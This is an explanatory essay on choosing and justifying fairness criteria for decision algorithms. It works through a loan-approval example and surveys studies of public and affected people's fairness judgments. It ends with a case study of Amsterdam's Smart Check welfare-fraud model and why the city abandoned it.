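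Going through the phases exposes choices that someone applying a fairness metric would take for granted. If the average body mass index is 30 among all patients but 34 in a group whose records are often incomplete, filling the gaps with 30 would make the patients with missing data look healthier than they probably are. According to the paper, the developers would need to justify how they fill gaps. They would also need to justify their models, which they chose because other diabetes researchers commonly used them, and their performance measures, which were the defaults in a software package. Those measures, accuracy and a related statistic called Cohen's kappa, don't compare groups of patients.

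Kaas and colleagues also ask whether the tool is fair to clinicians, which audits of patients' results don't cover. A doctor who turns out to be wrong might get the blame whether they overruled the tool or followed it. If the hospital expects doctors to monitor the tool, the case should include a reason why that is fair, such as time off from other duties.

The example shows how to build a case that the tool is fair by listing claims and suitable kinds of evidence, but it does not establish that the tool treats groups of patients equally well.

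### A justification for the loan model

The same method can turn the lender's statistic into an argument that someone could check. The claim "our model is fair" is too broad, since it also covers interest rates and the handling of complaints. The lender therefore starts with the narrower claim that the model does not treat group B unfairly relative to group A when choosing which applicants to approve.

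The lender uses equalized odds as its criterion and decides in advance that a gap of more than five percentage points in either error rate would count as a failure. Its evidence is the trial, in which the model would have approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups.

The moral part of the warrant is that applicants who would repay have an equal claim to a loan in both groups, and that those who would default have an equal claim to be spared a bad loan. The lender then records what else must be true, how it could support each assumption, and what would make it withdraw the fairness claim.

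| Assumption | Support | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The records are equally accurate for both groups | Bank statements for all 100 recorded defaulters in the trial | Three people in B whom the model would refuse turn out to have repaid, and nobody in A does |
| The trial was large enough | A repeat with 1,000 applicants in each group | A gap of more than five points in the larger trial |
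| What people are owed depends on whether they would repay | Interviews in which former borrowers describe the harm of defaulting | Defaults do little harm, so that most applicants would gain from a loan |
| A wrongful refusal costs both groups about the same | A survey of where refused applicants borrowed instead | Those in B mostly turn to much more expensive lenders |
| Both groups had a fair chance to apply | A comparison of who starts an application and who finishes it | Good borrowers in B give up more often because of a needless requirement |
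| No available model is clearly better for both groups | Tests of several other models on the trial data | A model that approves 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters at a similar cost |
| Applicants will continue to behave as they did in the trial | Loans to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse | A gap of more than five points among later applicants |

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on the records. If three of the refused "defaulters" in B had actually repaid, B would have 43 repayers, of whom the model would approve 32. That is 74%, compared with 80% in A, so the claim would fail by the lender's own standard. The trial has only 100 recorded defaulters, so the lender could feasibly check every one.

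The trial is also too small. With 60 repayers in one group and 40 in the other, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −16 to +16 percentage points, so the groups could tie exactly in the sample even if the real gap were more than three times what the lender will accept. A trial ten times the size would narrow the interval to about five points either way.

The claim could fail even if the error rates are equal, because a wrongful refusal may cost people more in one group than in the other. Suppose refused repayers in A pay an extra $50 each to borrow elsewhere, and those in B pay an extra $300. Averaged over all repayers in each group, the model's mistakes cost $10 per person in A (12 × $50 / 60) and $60 per person in B (8 × $300 / 40). The lender would then have to lower the error rate in B or reduce the cost another way, such as by offering a quick appeal to people who can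 show that they repaid earlier loans.

Until it has done this work, the lender can honestly say only that a small trial found no difference in error rates. That claim is less impressive than calling the model fair, but a critic would know exactly which part to dispute.

### Varying the moral assumptions

Checking records can't settle whether repayment should determine what people are owed. Cooper suggests testing moral assumptions the way researchers already test the mathematical assumptions in proofs about an algorithm's reliability, by relaxing or changing one and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. Cooper quotes the economist Edward Leamer, who wrote that "an inference is not believable if it is fragile".

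The lender can do this with two conclusions: that its current model treats the groups fairly, and that it should not approve 12 more people from B, of whom four would repay and eight would default. As before, a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower and a default −2.

| Moral assumption | Present model | After 12 more loans in B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same outcome have equal claims | Fair: 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters approved in each group | Worse: 90% of repayers and 33% of defaulters approved in B |
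| Approved applicants should be equally likely to succeed | Unfair: 86% repay in A and 73% in B | Worse: 64% repay in B |
| All applicants have an equal claim to a loan | Unfair: 56% approved in A and 44% in B | Better: 56% approved in each group |
| All applicants have an equal claim to benefit | Unfair: average benefit of 0.32 in A and 0.08 in B | Worse: −0.04 in B |
| The worse-off group should do as well as possible | Depends on the alternatives | Worse: B falls from 0.08 to −0.04 |

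The claim that the model is fair clearly holds under only one of these five assumptions, but the advice against the 12 loans holds under four. People who disagree about whether the model is fair could therefore agree not to make those loans, and they might also agree to look for a more accurate model. However, under the assumptions in the last two rows, making the loans would be better if a default did less than half as much harm as a repaid loan does good.

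Cooper's test shows which moral disagreements affect a decision. If the lender's staff would make the same decision under every view held among them, they can postpone the argument about what fairness is. Otherwise, they have found the assumption that needs defending, and the applicants affected should have a chance to challenge it. The test can't show which moral assumption is correct, because a conclusion may hold under five bad assumptions and fail under a good one, and somebody has to choose which assumptions to try.

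### Whether these methods change decisions

There is little evidence that writing assumptions down changes decisions. Most works that propose a method only illustrate it. Ruf and Detyniecki call their application of the Compass a thought experiment and accept that others could reach a different result for the same case. Kaas and colleagues applied their framework to a tool whose developers had already chosen the data, models and performance measures.

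The Aequitas developers worked on real projects, and by late 2018 their web application had served more than 2,400 sessions, though that figure measures interest in the tool rather than its influence. One of their audits examined a model that identified police officers at risk of harmful encounters with the public. The audit found differences by race, sex and marital status, but the paper describes the model as one the police department had already deployed in November 2017. In the other two projects, on reoffending and HIV care, the developers found that the existing method of choosing people was more biased than the model. A city might reasonably take that as grounds to use the model, though the comparison also depends on the choice of fairness metric.

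The tools have spread to some extent. Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* tells teams to consider which groups an algorithm might harm and then use a fairness tree to choose a definition. But in *Fairness Tree Workshop*, Cheng, Ghani and Rodolfa (2023) still described the usual process as unsystematic, with teams either picking a metric arbitrarily or calculating every metric they could. The workshop taught people to use the tree in discussions among several groups of stakeholders, which suggests that its developers had come to think a diagram alone was not enough.

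Research on documentation is slightly more encouraging. In 2021 Karen Boyd reported that datasheets, which describe how a dataset came about, helped engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. But an engineer who notices an issue may lack the authority or time to act on it. Mothilal and colleagues observe that assessments of such tools mostly look at whether people complete the sections. One such assessment, from 2024, covered 32,111 model cards, short descriptions of published models. A completed section can still be as uninformative as the "No" in the PaLM 2 report.

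Researchers could run a better test by giving some teams an assurance template or a fairness tree at the start of a project and leaving others to work as usual. They could then compare what the teams chose to predict, which criterion they used, and how often they changed or abandoned a system. They would also have to judge whether the changes were improvements, since a lending team that switches from equalized odds to demographic parity may make its borrowers worse off.

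The best example of a tested assumption changing a decision still comes from outside these methods. After Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost was a poor measure of need, the manufacturer of the health algorithm worked on a different prediction target. The case involved a specific assumption, a test that the assumption failed, and a better alternative.

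## Who should choose the criterion

Obermeyer and colleagues could use patients' health records to check whether cost measured need, but not to determine what two equally sick patients are owed or whether race was the right characteristic to compare. Somebody has to decide those questions, and the obvious candidates are developers, experts in the field where the system will operate, the public, and the people affected.

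The case for letting each candidate choose the criterion assumes that they understand something others don't and that they are entitled to decide. A developer may know exactly which criteria conflict and still have no right to choose between them for a borrower.

| Who chooses | What they are assumed to know | Why they might be entitled to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which criteria conflict, and what each costs in accuracy | They are responsible for what they build |
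| Domain experts | What the decision is for, and which mistakes do most harm | Their job already includes making such decisions |
| The public | What their society regards as fair | Institutions act in their name or under their laws |
| People affected | What a mistake costs the person it happens to | They live with the consequences |

Researchers have mostly studied one of these groups at a time, often practitioners, according to *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). That makes the four groups hard to compare directly.

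### Developers and domain experts

Developers often choose the fairness criterion by default. In *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) complained that any engineer with a data set could build a notion of fairness into a system without anyone else's agreement. The methods of the time left engineers to decide which groups to protect and what counted as a good decision, although knowing how to make a model satisfy equalized odds does not qualify someone to decide these things.

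Skirpan and Gorelick accept that some goals are less contentious than others. Almost everyone agrees on what a program that looks for tumours in radiology images should do, whereas people disagree a lot about predicting who will reoffend. But people who agree on a goal can still disagree about who should bear the mistakes, as Mittelstadt and colleagues' cancer screening example shows, so it may not be safe to leave even the tumour program to its developers.

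Domain experts know more about consequences, but what they notice depends on their job. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with employees of Kiva, a nonprofit that raises small loans online and uses a recommender system. Employees' roles often led them to favour the people they worked with most closely. At the lender in the loan example, debt collectors might worry most about borrowers who default, and branch staff about good applicants who are refused. Each group could choose a different criterion in good faith. Consulting every department would help, but no department deals with people who never apply.

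### Asking the public

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) argued that the right criterion for a setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there. They tried to find it by experiment, with 100 paid online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer.

Each test showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions that two equally accurate algorithms made about them. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. Suppose two of five women and two of five men will reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags the two men who will reoffend and two women who won't, so all four of its mistakes are about women. Algorithm 2 flags no men and four women, including the two who will reoffend, so it makes two mistakes about each sex. Someone who cares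 about demographic parity will object to algorithm 2, and someone who cares about equal error rates will object to algorithm 1.

With tests in random order, the researchers would have needed at least 600 per person to identify a criterion, so they used an adaptive method. A program started with four equally likely criteria, updated their probabilities after each answer, and then chose the test that should best distinguish between them. This reduced the number of tests to at most 20 per person. The table shows the share of participants whom the program matched to a criterion with a probability above 80%.

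| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that demographic parity best captures people's perception of fairness. They had predicted that most people would favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

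One reason for caution is that demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to apply by eye, since it requires no comparison with the true outcomes. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers calculated the disparities for participants in a smaller trial. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, which the paper wrongly describes as a majority. The main sample was also 74% liberal, though conservatives gave similar answers in the crime scenario.

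In a separate survey, participants chose among three algorithms. One was 99% accurate for men and 89% for women, another was 92% and 90%, and the third was 86% for both. The third is a case of levelling down, since it is less accurate for women than either alternative. Participants gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were higher, such as when the disease was skin cancer rather than flu. So even people who dislike unequal predictions may not want equality if it makes predictions much less accurate.

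### Cooper's two objections

Cooper objects that Srivastava and colleagues assume that people are good judges of fairness and that they agree about it. Cooper's example is affirmative action in the United States, which is meant to give people from marginalized groups the opportunities that others already have, but which some white Americans call reverse discrimination. If popular views of fairness can be unfair, matching them doesn't make a criterion fair.

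Some evidence suggests that people tolerate unfairness that benefits them. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), participants chose between a fair investment model and a biased one. Those disadvantaged by the bias chose the fair model at least half the time once its returns matched the biased model's. Those favoured by the bias never chose it that often when investing for themselves. But they may have recognized the bias and wanted the money anyway, so the experiment is better evidence about self-interest than about moral judgment. Srivastava's participants had nothing to gain from their answers, which the researchers list as a limitation, but it makes those answers better evidence about moral judgment.

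The 80% match may not show a consensus, because those participants knew nothing about why the groups differed, and a later study suggests that the reason matters a great deal. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data science groups, about a system for detecting cancer in two races. One question described a model trained only on race A that was 88% accurate and a model trained only on race B that was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems: 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B.

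When the separate models were equally accurate, or the question didn't give their accuracy, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to consider a system fairer if it kept the difference. Tong and colleagues infer that people's judgments depend on what they think caused a gap, which is what Friedler and colleagues' assumptions would lead us to expect. (Tong's paper is inconsistent about whether participants excused gaps that came from having less data on one race.) Srivastava's participants may have defaulted to demographic parity because they had no information about causes. A survey can show which criterion people would choose if a gap were real, but the lender still has to find out whether the gap is real.

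The result may also support Cooper's first objection. A system that is 88% accurate for both races is better for B and no worse for A than one that keeps the accuracy gap. If participants thought it less fair, their judgment is hard to defend, unless they doubted that anyone could build such a system.

Developers and loan officers can also judge unfairly and disagree, so Cooper's argument gives no reason to leave the choice to them. Cooper suggests giving more weight to the community most affected, but its members could also be unfair or divided. The community's claim to decide must therefore rest on what its members stand to lose, or on knowledge that others lack.

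### What the public gets wrong about people affected

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, provide evidence of such knowledge. They asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept faster but less accurate welfare decisions made by AI. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants. Non-claimants who tried to answer as a claimant would overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

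In the US sample of the preprint *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), participants answering for themselves would on average accept 2.4 percentage points less accuracy for a decision one week sooner. Claimants made up 21% of these participants, and their preference between human and AI decisions differed from that of non-claimants by an average of 5.9 points. The overall average is therefore only about one point from the non-claimants' average but nearly five from the claimants'. An agency that followed it would mostly be following the preferences of non-claimants, who had nothing at stake.

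The study is about whether to use AI, not which fairness criterion to use, but it shows that asking the public to imagine being claimants is a poor substitute for asking claimants.

### Eighteen people and 47 criteria

Most studies that ask participants to choose a fairness criterion give them a list. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people without AI training create their own criteria. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants examined a credit model based on 1,000 German records, said what fairness meant to them, and learned about eight existing metrics. With help from the researchers and a prototype tool, they then turned their ideas into criteria and saw whether the model met them.

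| How participants made the criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using an existing metric directly | 15 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers and everyone else |
| Combining existing metrics | 8 | Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for men and women |
| Creating a new outcome metric | 6 | Equal false positive rates for foreign and other workers, counting only shorter loans |
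| Creating a procedural rule | 18 | Credit history must count for more than anything else |

A menu limited to outcome statistics, such as the Aequitas tree, excludes the 18 procedural rules. Twelve participants wrote at least one of these rules, and four wrote only procedural rules, so those four would have found nothing they had asked for on the menu. If a bank offers applicants such a menu and most choose equal opportunity, the bank learns which option they prefer, but not whether they think equal opportunity makes a model fair.

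Menus can also offer too few groups to compare. Thirteen of the 18 participants wanted to protect people beyond the groups the law covers, such as those with more than two dependants. Only 2 of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric directly concerned age or gender. In *I think this is fair* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 26 participants also chose different metrics for different features, and some changed their priorities as they thought more about fairness.

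The counts depend partly on the set-up, because the tool had a module that invited participants to write procedural rules. Three of the six outcome metrics counted as new were the overall false negative rate, which experts already use. People can also ask for rules that don't achieve what they want. Ten of the procedural rules excluded features such as gender from training, although other features may reveal the same information. A developer could show participants what happens when the model leaves a feature out, and then ask whether they still want the rule.

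### Justification and dissent

Skirpan and Gorelick proposed in 2017 that a system can be fair only if its makers do two things. They must justify their choice of fairness definition, and how they measure it, for the particular setting. They must also give affected people a way to accept the system as fair or dissent, for example by contesting a result or through ongoing discussions with a community.

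The proposal covers more than the choice of a metric. Skirpan and Gorelick separate three questions: whether it is fair to build a system at all, whether there is a fair technical approach, and whether the results are fair. They thought researchers had neglected the first. Researchers had published peer-reviewed models that predicted mental health from social media, but when Facebook classified teenagers by feelings such as being "worthless", many users were angry. A justification for the research would not automatically justify what Facebook did.

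The proposal is too demanding as a definition of fairness, because Hedden's coin predictor treats everyone fairly even if nobody has a way to complain about it. The proposal is more plausible as a condition on authority. A lender that has given applicants no reasons and no way to object isn't entitled to declare the matter settled on their behalf. But a way to object doesn't guarantee agreement. In the welfare study, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and left claimants' basic opposition unchanged, according to the Max Planck Society's summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?*

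The proposal also doesn't say what must happen if the people affected say no. Amsterdam had to decide that in 2022.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a model for identifying welfare applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam began designing it in 2019, as a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud was emerging, and wanted to show that a city could do better. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project. The main articles are Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* and Guo and Geiger's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

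Caseworkers normally decide which applications look suspicious. Investigators can then demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and in more than half of these cases they find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher success rate. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include gender, nationality or age.

For its fairness criterion, the city chose an equal false positive share:

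people wrongly flagged in a group / everyone in the group

It reasoned that because needless investigations harm people, groups should bear that burden equally. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and other measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
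| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

As with COMPAS, the direction of the bias depends on the measure. Flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every other measure.

The city's criterion also differs from equal false positive rates, which are calculated only among people who should not be flagged. The figures imply that those people made up 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to justify it, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. An innocent applicant might well have chosen a different criterion, because the city's equalizes wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group, not as a share of the innocent ones.

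### The council's objections

The city consulted its data protection officer, a data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which all approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, records three objections:

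- Treating characteristics such as age as risk factors for fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables from the model and continued the project. That answered part of the first objection, but the other two were mainly about whether the city should build the model at all. The project's manager told the journalists that the council was too emotional about the benefits system ever to support the idea. Amsterdam had justified its criterion and given affected people a way to dissent, so on a literal reading it met Skirpan and Gorelick's conditions. But this council could only advise, and members of the elected city council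 learned of the project in the month set for its pilot.

### The correction and the pilot

In the city's test on applications from 2021 and 2022, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city almost eliminated this gap by reweighting the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases.

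Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The table shows which applicants each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
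| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The journalists also found that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. But the city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better and produce fewer false positives, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

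The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because the pilot was small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. But a city that promises a fair model needs evidence of fairness, which an inconclusive test doesn't provide.

In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

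### Which assumptions failed

The clearest failure was assuming that a correction that worked on earlier applications would work on new ones. The city was right to test this before relying on the model. The reason for the reversal is still unclear.

The city also assumed that its training data resembled the people it would judge. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. This difference probably explains why the model flagged too many applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved that problem, but not the reversed bias.

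The labels were doubtful. The city admitted that they depended on subjective judgment, and it found in its own check that caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more than others.

Another mistaken assumption was that removing one disparity would not affect the others. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city had not checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, had warned that the correction might also leave migrant women worse off, because it treated migrants as a single group.

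The council's opposition did not depend on any of these failures, because even an unbiased model would have processed everyone's data to find a small number of irregularities. The council's members had a better claim than the developers to judge whether that intrusion was worthwhile, because they knew what an investigation was like and had no project to defend. They were less able to predict how reweighting would affect new applicants, which only a test could show.

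Stopping Smart Check did not give applicants a fair process either, because it left the decisions with caseworkers, whom the city had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The council had long said the existing system was also discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times, according to Guo and Geiger.
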